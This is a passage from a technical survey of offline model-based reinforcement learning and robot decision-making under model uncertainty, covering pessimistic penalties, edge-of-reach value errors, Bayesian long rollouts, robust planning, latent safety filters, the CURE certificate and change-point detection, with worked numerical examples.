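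Researchers usually compare these methods on D4RL, a collection of logs from simulated tasks. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. Each locomotion task has several logs, from a random policy, a partly trained one ("medium"), the whole training history of such a policy ("medium-replay" or "mixed"), or a mixture of medium and expert data. Over 12 logs, Kidambi and colleagues reported average scores of 64.4 for MOReL, 36.6 for MOPO and 54.9 for Conservative Q-Learning.

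This gap is weak evidence that halting works better than a penalty. The MOPO scores that Luo and colleagues list, from newer code and updated logs, average 67.8, so the implementation and the data version matter at least as much as the design.

MOPO's more distinctive result was that its penalty still allowed the policy to leave the logged behaviour when a new goal required it. Yu and colleagues took logs of a simulated cheetah running and rewarded the policy for jumping as well. MOPO reached a return of 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best logged episode and 2,971 for MBPO, which has no penalty. When an ant-like robot had to walk at an angle of 30 degrees, MOPO scored 2,531, compared with 2,312 for the best logged episode and 14 for MBPO.

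### Correcting for two shifts separately

MOPO and MOReL use a single score, whether the model is wrong or the policy has merely moved away from the log. SAMBO, the method of Luo and colleagues, gives each shift its own term in the reward:

r̃ = log r + α log [ p(s′ | s, a) / p_θ(s′ | s, a) ] + β log [ π(a | s) / π_b(a | s) ]

Here α and β are tunable weights. The α term corrects for model bias by lowering the reward for imagined transitions that are more likely in the model than in reality. The β term applies to logged data and raises the reward for actions that the new policy takes more often than the old one did. Most offline methods discourage departing from the old policy in this way. Luo and colleagues argue that training on logged data already keeps the policy close to the old behaviour and slows learning.

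Neither ratio is known, so SAMBO trains two classifiers. One estimates the probability C that a transition came from the real log rather than the model, and SAMBO uses log [ C / (1 − C) ] as the model-bias term.

In practice, the α term penalises unfamiliar actions as well as model bias, because this classifier's output also depends on how common the state and action are in each dataset. Suppose the model is perfect, but right pushes make up 5% of the log and 50% of the imagined data. For a right push, C is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 0.09, and the term is log 0.1 = −2.3, although the model has no bias.

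Luo and colleagues compared their method, SAMBO, with others on 12 D4RL logs. SAMBO scored highest on three, two of them collected by random policies. MOBILE, a 2023 method that penalises disagreement about the value of the next state, scored highest on five, including all three medium-expert logs. Luo and colleagues name classifier accuracy as SAMBO's main limitation, since poor classifiers make training unstable.

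### A perfect model makes training collapse

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether model error is the main obstacle by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and leaving the rest of the training procedure unchanged. The table shows the D4RL score for each task, averaged over three logs. The last two columns are for RAVL, their proposed remedy.

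| Task | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

With the true dynamics there is no model uncertainty, so the penalties in MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE are all zero. Sims and colleagues therefore take the MOBILE result to hold for every method that adds such a penalty to the same basic procedure. Scores collapsed almost completely on Walker2d and severely on two of the three Hopper logs, but two of the three HalfCheetah scores barely changed.

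The cause is the combination of short rollouts and the way these methods learn values. A network Q estimates the return from taking action a in state s, and training repeatedly applies the update

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

Each update corrects the value at a state s using the value at the next state s′. The final state of a k-step rollout appears only as s′. This is harmless if other rollouts pass through that state earlier. Sims and colleagues call a state *edge-of-reach* if some policy can reach it at step k but no policy can reach it sooner. Training uses the values of these states but never corrects them.

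Suppose every logged block position is within 10 cm of the middle of the table, a push moves the block up to 2 cm, and rollouts last five pushes. Positions between 18 and 20 cm from the middle can then occur only at the end of a rollout. If the network assigns a value of 100 to a position at 19 cm whose true value is 0, then with γ = 0.99 it overestimates the value of the state one push earlier by 99 and the state five pushes earlier by 95. The policy learns to push blocks outwards, and no imagined experience corrects the error. Raising the values of nearby positions can also raise the value at 19 cm, because the same network represents them all.

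A result on a Walker2d log supports this explanation. When Sims and colleagues trained on the learned model without a penalty, estimated values rose above 10 billion. Errors in the model's rewards could explain values that high only if the imagined rewards were about 100 million per step, but they averaged 3.96, the same as the true rewards.

The other evidence comes from a small two-dimensional world. Training used the true dynamics and 10-step rollouts, although episodes lasted 30 steps, and it collapsed in the same way. When the researchers inserted the correct values at edge-of-reach states, which made up only 0.4% of the states in training, the policy learned successfully.

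### RAVL and the credit for earlier results

RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning) trains several value networks, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates in every update:

Q_n(s, a) ← r + γ · min_i Q_i(s′, π(s′))

The networks tend to agree about states they have trained on and disagree about edge-of-reach states, so taking the minimum mainly lowers the values that training never corrects. An added loss term keeps the networks diverse. RAVL needs no uncertainty estimate from the dynamics model and works with both learned and true dynamics.

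Edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the log, where a dynamics model is also uncertain, so a penalty on model uncertainty partly suppresses them as a side effect. On three D4RL logs, MOPO's penalty correlated with the disagreement among RAVL's value networks, with coefficients of 0.27 to 0.49. Sims and colleagues conclude that this side effect explains the penalties' earlier success on D4RL more than protection from model errors does.

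The collapse is strong evidence that the penalties had an effect besides correcting the model. It is weaker evidence that model errors are unimportant, because the learned models for these tasks are already accurate over short rollouts. On a benchmark with camera images, where models are harder to learn, Sims and colleagues found that RAVL did better when it kept a penalty on model uncertainty.

The argument also depends on short rollouts. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes the claim that MOReL does not need severely truncated rollouts, so the criticism may apply less to MOReL as originally designed. But for methods that use short rollouts, a high D4RL score is poor evidence that the uncertainty score detects the model's errors under a new policy.

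### Averaging over models instead of fearing the worst

Longer rollouts would reach more states, but model errors would accumulate over more steps. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes this as a conflict between bias from the value estimate at the end of a short rollout and bias from the model's predictions during a long one.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, choose long rollouts and drop the penalty. Their method, NEUBAY, maximises the average return over the models m that remain plausible given the log, where a fully pessimistic method maximises the worst return:

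pessimistic: max_π min_m J(π, m)

Bayesian: max_π E_m[ J(π, m) ]

Suppose two models of the tray are equally plausible. Right pushes succeed 90% of the time in one and 40% in the other, and left pushes succeed 60% of the time in both. In the worst case a right push is worth 3.6 and a left push is worth 5.4, so the pessimistic policy pushes left. On average a right push is worth 5.85, so the Bayesian policy pushes right.

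The Bayesian policy can do even better if it faces many blocks and can base its actions on earlier outcomes. A few right pushes are usually enough to identify the correct model, and the policy can then use the better action. Its average return per block approaches (8.1 + 5.4) / 2 = 6.75. A policy trained with the average objective can learn this strategy in imagination if its input includes the history of the episode.

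Ni and colleagues tested the idea on a choice between two slot machines. The logged data covered only one, which paid out half the time. An agent trained with a large enough penalty always played the familiar machine. The Bayesian agent briefly tried the other one and then settled on the better of the two. It earned slightly less than the penalized agent when the unfamiliar machine was worse, and clearly more when that machine was better. Because the Bayesian agent explores after deployment, when its mistakes have real consequences, Ni and colleagues suggest restoring penalties where safety is critical.

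### How NEUBAY keeps long rollouts usable

NEUBAY approximates the set of plausible models with an ensemble of 100 networks and keeps the same network for a whole rollout, as in TS∞. Each rollout begins at a random point in a real trajectory, and the policy receives the full history before that point. The rollout stops only when ensemble disagreement exceeds the highest value found anywhere in the log, or when the episode would have ended.

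The model also uses layer normalisation, which rescales its internal features at every step. This limits how far a single prediction can move the state, so the predicted state can drift at most in proportion to the number of steps. Without layer normalisation, predicted states in one test diverged after about 10 steps.

Long rollouts help because they reduce the influence of untrained values. After H imagined steps, the target for the first action is

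r_1 + γ r_2 + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H Q(final state)

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, discounting shrinks an error in the value estimate at the end of a rollout to 95% of its size after 5 steps and to 8% after 250. On most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of NEUBAY's rollouts lasted at least N steps, where N ranged from 64 to 512 depending on the task.

Stopping earlier made the results much worse. The average score on 12 D4RL locomotion logs was 80.1 when the threshold was the maximum disagreement in the log, 69.6 at the 99.9% quantile, 45.1 at the 99% quantile and 22.5 at the 90% quantile. The policies failed because the value estimates became far too high. A cautious stopping rule can therefore cause overestimation when nothing else limits the estimates.

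### Where each approach does better

Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with published results on 33 logs. The table gives NEUBAY's average scores and those of the best competitor, or, in the last two rows, the best competitor that also uses a model.

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, 12 logs | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL locomotion, 9 logs with narrow coverage | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
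| Adroit, a robot manipulating objects, 6 logs | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| AntMaze, a robot navigating mazes, 6 logs | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

The other methods in the table are all pessimistic, and each beat NEUBAY on average. NEUBAY exceeded the previous best average score on seven individual logs, but only three of those gains were statistically significant.

NEUBAY's performance depended more on the type of data than on the benchmark. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality logs and on 5 of 7 logs with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 logs with medium quality and narrow coverage. This fits the slot-machine example, since exploring can help more when the logged behaviour is poor.

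A more direct comparison adds a penalty to NEUBAY and changes nothing else. A small penalty left the D4RL locomotion average almost unchanged, at 80.4, while the largest one lowered it to 57.4. The effect varied widely between logs. On Hopper's medium log, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. On the four AntMaze tasks where NEUBAY scored above zero, even the smallest penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0.

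How much memory helps also varies by benchmark. A version of the policy that saw only the current state scored 75.8 on D4RL locomotion, compared with 80.1 for the full version, and did slightly better than the full version on NeoRL. Adapting during the episode therefore explains little of NEUBAY's performance on locomotion. It seems to matter far more in AntMaze, where the version without memory scored 1.3.

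### Between the average and the worst case

Several methods from 2026 let the engineer choose a compromise between these objectives. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) draws N models from a larger pool, keeps the k models that predict the lowest value q for the next step, and weights each in proportion to exp(−q / η). A small η puts nearly all the weight on the model with the lowest q, and a large η weights the k models almost equally.

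With η = 4.5, this rule gives the two tray models, whose right-push values are 3.6 and 8.1, weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The right push is then worth 4.8, and the policy pushes left. With η = 20, the right push is worth 5.6, and the policy pushes right. The engineer still has to choose η, as with MOPO's λ.

In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drop the uncertainty penalty and train on transitions from randomly sampled models. They give more weight to models whose predictions are consistent with the current value estimates, and they keep the policy close to a reference policy. Because the weights depend on the value network, errors in its estimates could lead the method to favour models that share those errors. Keeping the policy close to the reference also partly replaces the penalty.

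These two papers share a first author and take opposite positions on pessimism, yet both report state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks. Such results are therefore not enough to determine how much pessimism a new task needs.

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats predicted return and uncertainty as separate objectives and trains a set of policies that balance them differently, instead of choosing a single penalty in advance. This suits an agent that can continue learning online, because it can use real experience to find out which balance works.

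A purely offline agent cannot test its policies in the real environment, but the published scores often rely on such tests. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each log by running the trained policies in the real simulator, and they say this is common practice, including for the methods they compared against. The scores therefore show what each method can achieve with well-chosen settings. For an engineer who has only a log, Ni and colleagues suggest testing candidate policies in the learned ensemble, which would again make the choice of settings depend on the model's own uncertainty.

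## Choosing actions when the model may be wrong

Several models may fit a robot's data equally well but rank its available actions differently. A decision rule uses their conflicting predictions to choose one action.

### Four decision rules

Suppose a robot can push a block hard, firmly or gently, and four equally plausible models predict the value of each push. Models A, B and C agree, but in model D a hard push tips the block over.

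| Action | Models A, B and C | Model D | Average | Worst case | Average minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard push | 10 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Firm push | 7 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Gentle push | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The hard push has the best average, the gentle push has the best worst case, and the firm push has the best lower bound. Under a fourth rule, the robot takes the action with the best average unless its value falls below a limit in some plausible model, in which case the robot refuses it and uses a fallback. With a limit of 2, the robot rejects the hard push and calls an operator, which is worth 3.5 after accounting for the delay. The robot checks only the action with the best average, so it never considers the gentle push, which is worth 4 in every model.

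A cautious choice can still have high regret. If model A is right, the gentle push has a regret of 6 and calling the operator has a regret of 6.5. The hard push has a regret of at most 4, which occurs if model D is right, and the firm push has a regret of at most 3.

The rules also differ in how they treat unlikely models. If model D had a probability of 1% instead of 25%, the hard push would have an average of 9.9 and a lower bound of 8.9, the highest on both measures. The worst-case rule would still choose the gentle push because it ignores probabilities. The Lucid World Model's rule, which shrinks imagined rewards when trust is low, needs no list of models. None of the first three rules helps if all four models are wrong about the gentle push.

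### Planning against the worst model in a set

Robust planning applies the worst-case rule to whole policies, as the fully pessimistic objective did in offline training. It looks for the policy with the highest return under the least favourable member of an uncertainty set U, which contains the transition distributions that might be correct:

max_π min_{P ∈ U} J(π, P)

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) relates robust planning to a two-player game in which one player picks the policy and an adversary picks the transitions from a set of possible distributions. If the true distribution is in the set, the policy's worst-case return cannot exceed its true return. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) describes this lower bound as protection against model error and suggests choosing the set's size using confidence intervals or knowledge of the task.

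The uncertainty set can be too small or too large. Suppose a learned model predicts that a push has an 80% chance of earning 10, and the robot could instead earn 6 for certain. If the set includes chances as low as 70%, the push is worth at least 7 on average under the set, so the robot pushes. If the real chance is 55%, the set was too small, and the robot earns 5.5 on average, 0.5 less than the certain option. If the set includes chances as low as 50%, the worst case is 5, so the robot takes the certain 6. If the model was right, the robot then earns 2 less on average than it would have by pushing.

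The shape of the set matters too. Most algorithms assume the set is rectangular, which *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as letting the uncertainty at each state-action pair vary independently of the others. This makes the problem much easier to solve, but it lets the adversary combine models that could not all be true. Suppose each push of a block earns 5, or 1 if the block sticks. The block sticks on the left half of the table in one model and on the right half in another. A robot that pushes once on each half earns 6 under either model, but a rectangular adversary can make the block stick both times, for a total of 2.

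Foffano (2022), in *REAL Reinforcement Learning*, built an adversary of this kind from an ensemble of three networks by training a second policy to pick the network that was worst for the agent at each transition. On small control tasks, training against this adversary gave better results than assuming the learned dynamics were correct. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) argues that worst-case analysis is too pessimistic because it treats the environment as an opponent, and points to methods that average over part of the set instead.

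### Error tubes around a plan

In a latent world model, an engineer can't set the size of the uncertainty set from physical knowledge, because latent coordinates have no units. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, estimate it from the model's errors on held-out data. Their controller, SLS², works in three steps:

1. A second network predicts the size and shape of the model's error for each state and action. Conformal calibration scales this prediction into an ellipsoid that should contain the real error with probability 1 − δ/T, where T is the number of planned steps and δ is the acceptable failure rate for the whole plan.
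2. The planner chooses a trajectory together with a feedback rule that corrects deviations from it. It carries the ellipsoids forward in time, which produces a tube around the trajectory.
3. The planner requires the whole tube to stay among states that a classifier labels safe, and inside a region that holds most of the calibration data.

Feedback narrows the tube of possible states around the planned path. If the model can be wrong by up to 0.2 cm at each step on a flat table, the error can reach 1 cm after five steps without feedback. If feedback halves any existing deviation at each step, the error after five steps is at most 0.2 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625) ≈ 0.39 cm, so the robot can plan a path closer to an obstacle.

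The real latent trajectory stays inside the tube for all T steps with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that three assumptions hold. The errors during the plan must be exchangeable with the calibration errors, meaning that their order carries no information. The ellipsoids along the planned trajectory must be large enough for the states the robot actually visits, and the feedback rule must work for every error the ellipsoids allow in a linear approximation of the dynamics.

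Exchangeability is a strong assumption here because a planner may favour actions that the model overrates. Staying near the calibration data reduces this problem but does not remove it. The guarantee covers latent states, so physical safety also depends on the classifier. Splitting the allowed failure probability δ evenly over the steps requires more calibration data. For δ = 0.1 and ten steps, each step is allowed a 1% failure probability, so a finite ellipsoid needs at least 99 calibration transitions.

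Nath and colleagues tested the controller in simulation on about 35 start-goal pairs per task. The table shows how often each method reached the goal without breaking a constraint.

| Task and constraint | SLS² | Same planner without tubes | Latent safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-jointed arm, limit on one joint's angle | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Moving a cube, limit on the gripper's height | 94% | 28% | 0% |
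| Two arms moving a rope around an obstacle | 89% | 61% | 37% |

The tubes made a large difference on the two harder tasks and added little computing time. On the rope task, SLS² never hit the obstacle in 35 runs, but the true collision rate could still be as high as about 8%. The researchers also moved a real rope with their planner, but without the safety constraints.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

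A safety filter leaves the task to another policy, or to a human operator, and takes over only when the proposed action looks dangerous. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, build one on a latent world model. Apart from a discount factor, its safety value is

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a V(z′) }

where z is the latent state, z′ the predicted next state, and ℓ(z) is negative if z is a failure. V(z) is the lowest value of ℓ on the best path the robot could take from z, so a negative value means that failure is unavoidable. When the proposed action would lead to a state with a value near zero or below, the filter substitutes the action with the highest safety value.

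This fails when the training data don't include a particular accident. In one example, the data had no cases of a simulated car entering an obstacle. When the researchers had the model predict what would happen if the car drove into one, the predicted car jumped to a safe place. The predicted state resembled the training data, like the drifting rollouts that Berger and colleagues found, so a check on the state alone would have missed the error.

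Seo and colleagues therefore measure how much the ensemble's predictions of a transition disagree, given the current state and action. They count any transition with disagreement above a threshold as a failure, along with the failures in the data. Because the safety value accounts for future failures, the filter can steer the robot away before an unfamiliar transition becomes unavoidable.

Conformal calibration uses held-out trajectories that resemble the training data to set the threshold. If new trajectories come from the same distribution as the held-out ones and both error rates are set to 5%, at least 95% of the new trajectories will have no more than 5% of their steps above the threshold. This limits false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter will flag an unfamiliar transition, because the calibration data contain none.

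In a test with a simulated car, using data that contained no failures, the calibrated filter correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced accuracy on unsafe states to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 reduced accuracy on safe states to 85%.

The main simulated test, run from 1,000 random starting conditions, was to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one.

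| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar transitions | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| The same, but using total variance | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The last row shows why the type of uncertainty matters. The filter that used total variance also avoided transitions that were noisy but well understood, so the robot often ran out of time. On a real robot playing Jenga, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, and the tower fell less often with the new filter than with one based only on the recorded failures. They give no guarantee for the filter as a whole. The robot has to start in a safe and familiar state, and the model can still mispredict a familiar transition.

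### Calibrated disturbances in latent space

An outcome can also be uncertain in a familiar situation. A robot that slides a fried egg off a spatula may land it properly or flip it over, depending on how oily the spatula is. A filter that averages over the model's predicted outcomes can rate such an action as safe. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) replaces the average with the worst plausible outcome. Its method, LUCID, adds an adversary that changes the predicted distribution of the next latent state. The new distribution must stay within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence (the radius) of the original, and almost all of its states must resemble the training data.

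For a Gaussian prediction with standard deviation σ, a radius of 2 lets the adversary move the mean by up to 2σ. That is 1 cm if σ is 0.5 cm, but only 0.1 cm if σ is 0.05 cm. The method therefore offers little protection where the model's error is large but σ is small.

Seo and Bajcsy calibrate the radius on the largest divergence in each held-out trajectory. If a new trajectory is exchangeable with those, then with at least the chosen probability, the distribution inferred from its real observations stays within the radius at every step. They note that this coverage may weaken once the adversary steers rollouts away from the calibration data. Because the adversary is a neural network trained with penalties instead of hard limits, it can also miss the worst outcome or leave the set.

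One experiment measured the harm from a badly sized set by simulating a car pushed off course by random disturbances, a problem for which the correct answer could be computed.

| Uncertainty set | Unsafe states rated safe | Safe states rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Half the calibrated radius | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Calibrated radius | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| Twice the calibrated radius | 0.7% | 73.3% |
| Calibrated radius, without the limit on unfamiliar states | 0.0% | 75.9% |

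The last row shows that the filter needs the second limit even when the radius is well chosen. Without it, the adversary generated accidents that could not happen, and the filter rejected most safe states.

In a simulated task, a robot tilted one block so that another slid off it onto a third. The friction and mass were random. LUCID reduced one policy's failure rate from 54% to 19% and raised its success rate from 44% to 73%. A filter that used average outcomes left the failure rate at 54%. Taking the worst of several sampled outcomes reduced it only to 50%, probably because a few samples rarely include the worst case.

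The researchers also replayed 100 successful human demonstrations, each under 20 physical settings. With LUCID, 77 of the 100 avoided failure in every setting, compared with 10 without a filter. But the success rate was nearly the same, 34% with LUCID and 33% without it, so in this test the filter mostly turned failures into unfinished attempts.

On a real robot serving eggs, the filter reduced failures from 44% to 13%. Using LUCID to choose among several action sequences proposed by a policy also raised the success rate from 35% to 70% in 20 trials per method.

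### A regret bound from model error and support

All these controllers take the model as given and plan cautiously around its errors. In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether a video world model is good enough for choosing actions and, if not, what would improve it. Their method is CURE (Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore).

The robot sees a scene x and picks one action a from a fixed list. The world model generates videos of the result, and their average score û(x, a) is the action's predicted value. The true expected value is μ(x, a). The regret of a planner π is the average gap between the true value of the best action in each scene and that of the actions π chooses. Kim and colleagues bound it by

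regret ≤ ε · ‖ α_best − α_π ‖ + E[ û(best action) − û(π) ]

Here α is the density ratio between a planner's action probabilities and those of the behaviour policy, and the double bars denote the root mean square over the logged data. The model error ε is the root mean square of μ − û after subtracting its average over the actions in each scene, so an error that is the same for every action in a scene doesn't contribute to ε.

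The bound follows in three steps:

1. Write each true value as the prediction plus an error. The predictions give the last term of the bound.
2. The errors contribute the difference between the two planners' action probabilities, multiplied by the error of each action. Reweighting by the density ratio turns this into an average over the logged data.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares.

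In the tray example, 95% of the logged pushes are to the left and 5% to the right. The model predicts success rates of 0.61 for left and 0.90 for right, and the true rates are 0.60 and 0.40. After centring, the errors are 0.245 and −0.245, so ε = 0.245. A planner that always pushes right has density ratios of 0 for left and 20 for right, while the best planner, which always pushes left, has 1.05 and 0. The root mean square of the difference is 4.59. The bound on regret is 0.245 × 4.59 + (0.61 − 0.90) ≈ 0.83, and the actual regret is 0.20.

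### The certificate

The bound can't be computed in practice, because nobody knows the best action. Kim and colleagues therefore compare the planner with each fixed action b:

Cert_b = E[ û(π) − û(b) ] − ε̂ · ‖ α̂_b − α̂_π ‖

The first term is the model's predicted improvement over b. The second allows for model error and weak support. We estimate ε̂ on held-out clips and α̂ from a fitted behaviour policy. The model passes if Cert_b is above −τ for every action b, where τ is a small tolerance.

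For the planner that always pushes right, the certificate against left is 0.29 − 1.12 = −0.83, so the model fails at any reasonable tolerance. Now suppose right pushes make up half the log, and the extra data have corrected the predictions to 0.61 and 0.42. The planner then pushes left. With ε = 0.005 and a root mean square difference of 2 between the ratios, the certificate against right is (0.61 − 0.42) − 2 × 0.005 = 0.18, so the model passes.

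This test compares the planner only with fixed actions, so a planner that passes can still have high regret. In FuzzyBear, a planner that hugs every bear does at least as well as either fixed action but earns only half as much as one that looks at the bear first. A second version of the certificate applies the same formula to a single scene and bounds the regret of that decision by τ. It checks only actions with enough support, so it can't rule out a better action among the others.

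### Acting, reweighting, more rollouts or new data

CURE trains three versions of the world model on the same data. One uses ordinary training. Another uses the debiased training of Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions*, which gives more weight to rarely logged actions. The last continues that training with weights that favour the planner's own actions. CURE then works through four decisions:

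1. **Certify.** If at least one version passes, go to step 3. If none does and the budget allows, collect data.
2. **Explore.** Find the actions with too little support. If the model predicts that the planner beats one of them, the data can't confirm that prediction, so try such actions for real, add the clips, retrain and certify again.
3. **Upweight.** Among the versions that pass, keep the one whose lowest certificate is highest.
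4. **Rollout.** In each new scene, list the actions whose predicted values are within 2ε̂ of the highest. If there is only one, take it. If any of the listed actions has weak support, collect data. Otherwise double the number of rollouts and candidate actions and check again, until one action remains or the computing budget runs out.

The number of clips to collect comes from a simple formula. An action has enough support if its density ratio under a uniform choice of actions is at most a cap M. With n logged clips and K possible actions, the shortfall for action b in scene x is

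d(x, b) = n · max( 0, 1/(K·M) − π̂_b(b | x) )

where π̂_b(b | x) is the estimated probability that the behaviour policy takes action b. With 10,000 clips, 10 actions and M = 20, each action needs a probability of 0.5%, or 50 clips. An action that the behaviour policy takes 0.1% of the time is 40 clips short, and one that it never takes is 50 short. CURE samples new scene-action pairs in proportion to these shortfalls.

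### Trusted decisions and convincing videos

Kim and colleagues tested CURE on simulated ball-kicking, a simulated robot arm, and tabletop pushing, both in simulation and on real video. They varied support by having the behaviour policy depart from its default action in 0.5% of clips (low support), 5% (partial) or 25% (high). They scaled regret so that the best action scores 0 and a random one scores 1.

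In simulated tabletop pushing, 22% of decisions passed the certificate. Their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When the arm had to push a block, average regret was 0.07 for decisions that passed and 0.38 for the rest. Part of this gap reflects differences between datasets, since in tabletop pushing 37% of decisions passed at high support and only 4% at low support. But the certificate also correlated with regret within a single trained model, with a rank correlation of −0.40.

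Video quality did not identify good decisions. Within a single model, the correlation between regret and PSNR, a measure of how closely a generated video matches the real one pixel by pixel, was about −0.03. The 22% of decisions with the best PSNR had higher regret than the rest, 0.49 against 0.26. The ordinary model also did better than CURE's model on Fréchet Video Distance, a measure of realism on which lower is better, scoring 22 against 80, yet its regret was 3.1 times as high. A model can generate a sharp video of the arm reaching its target after an action that would miss it, or a blurred video that still shows the right endpoint.

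### Comparison with pessimistic rules

Kim and colleagues compared CURE with versions of the worst-case and lower-bound rules. The table shows average regret over four tasks. At low support, every method except the first had the same 300 extra clips.

| Method | Low support | Partial support | High support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no remedy | 0.693 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Ordinary model plus new clips at low support | 0.436 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
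| Worst imagined rollout | 0.460 | 0.279 | 0.146 |
| Average minus a multiple of the standard deviation | 0.462 | 0.276 | 0.146 |
| Lower bound from ten models | 0.428 | 0.236 | 0.127 |
| CURE, 4 rollouts per action | 0.385 | 0.192 | 0.121 |
| CURE, 16 rollouts per action | 0.385 | 0.178 | 0.107 |

CURE's regret was 10% to 25% below that of the best pessimistic rule, which used the lower bound from ten models. The pessimistic rules used 4 rollouts per action. When CURE also used 4, its regret was lower by 10% at low support, 19% at partial support and 5% at high support. The ten-model rule, though, needs the compute to train and run ten models. At low support, most of CURE's improvement over the ordinary model came from the new clips, which any of these rules could also use.

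The best remedy depended on support. In simulated tabletop pushing with partial support, debiased training reduced regret from 0.25 to 0.17, and favouring the planner's own actions reduced it further to 0.14. For the model that favoured those actions, scoring 128 candidate actions instead of 16 reduced regret from 0.39 to 0.18. At low support, neither reweighting nor more candidates helped on this task, because the clips needed to correct the model were missing. Debiased training made results worse when the arm had to push a block, and CURE kept the ordinary model in that case.

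Regret also depended on how the new clips were chosen. At low support, 300 clips chosen by CURE's rule reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29. The same number from the old behaviour policy reduced it to 0.38, as did clips chosen where the model was most uncertain. Choosing actions uniformly did almost as well as CURE, at 0.31, because nearly every action was short of data. CURE's rule was more useful for dividing a budget among datasets with different support, where it matched an even split of 900 clips with 600.

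### Where the certificate does not apply

CURE assumes no confounding. Both ε̂ and the density ratios come from the log, so they can't reveal a violation. With enough data on both options in the 90/10 version of FuzzyBear, for example, CURE would certify a plan to leave home and hug every bear, although that plan earns 0.25 and staying home earns 0.6.

The planner also chooses a single action for the whole video. A robot that chooses a new action after every step would need density ratios for sequences of actions, and in the tray example, the ratio for two right pushes is 400. The certificate would then fail more often or need far more data to pass.

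The results on real video are weaker evidence than those from simulation because the researchers could not carry out actions that the recorded robots had not taken, so a separate model scored them. Trying a missing action takes only computing time in simulation, but it could be dangerous on a real robot. The formula for choosing new clips counts only how many actions are missing, so in a game of Jenga it could select the same unfamiliar pushes that Seo and colleagues' filter is designed to prevent.

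## When the environment's dynamics are changed

Most methods so far assume that the environment still responds to actions as it did in the logged data. A mechanism shift breaks this assumption because the same action in the same state now has different outcomes.

Suppose a braking command lowers a wheeled robot's speed on a dry warehouse floor by 0.5 metres per second on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then someone mops the floor, and the same command lowers the speed by only 0.4.

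### Why the model's confidence stays the same

The robot approaches a shelf on the wet floor at its usual speed and evaluates braking. Its model receives the same state and action as the day before, so the networks in the ensemble make the same predictions and disagree by the same amount. The action is as common in the log as before, so the support score is also unchanged. Friction affects none of the inputs to these scores. If the camera could see the water, a score might rise, as the Lucid World Model's uncertainty did in altered rooms. Prediction sets calibrated on the dry floor lose coverage without warning.

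The change first appears in the residual, the difference between the actual and predicted speed. After braking, the robot is now typically 0.1 metres per second faster than predicted, which is one standard deviation. A single residual of that size is weak evidence of a change, because 16% of residuals on the dry floor are at least that large in the same direction. But the average of 16 residuals has a standard deviation of only 0.025 metres per second, so an average of 0.1 is four standard deviations from zero.

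### Adding up the residuals

CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control, accumulates this evidence with a running total:

W_t = max( 0, W_{t−1} + log [ p_new(outcome) / p_old(outcome) ] )

It raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold h. For the robot, the logarithm equals z − 0.5, where z is the residual in standard deviations. The logarithm averages −0.5 on the dry floor, so W keeps returning to zero, and +0.5 on the wet floor, so W climbs.

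*Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) applies this test to learned dynamics models. Setting h = |log α| keeps the false alarm rate at or below α per step, and the expected delay is roughly h divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old outcomes. With α = 0.001, h is 6.9 and the robot needs about 14 brakings to detect the change. If the test is tuned to the size of the change, a change of two standard deviations would take 3 or 4 brakings to detect, and a change of half a standard deviation about 55.

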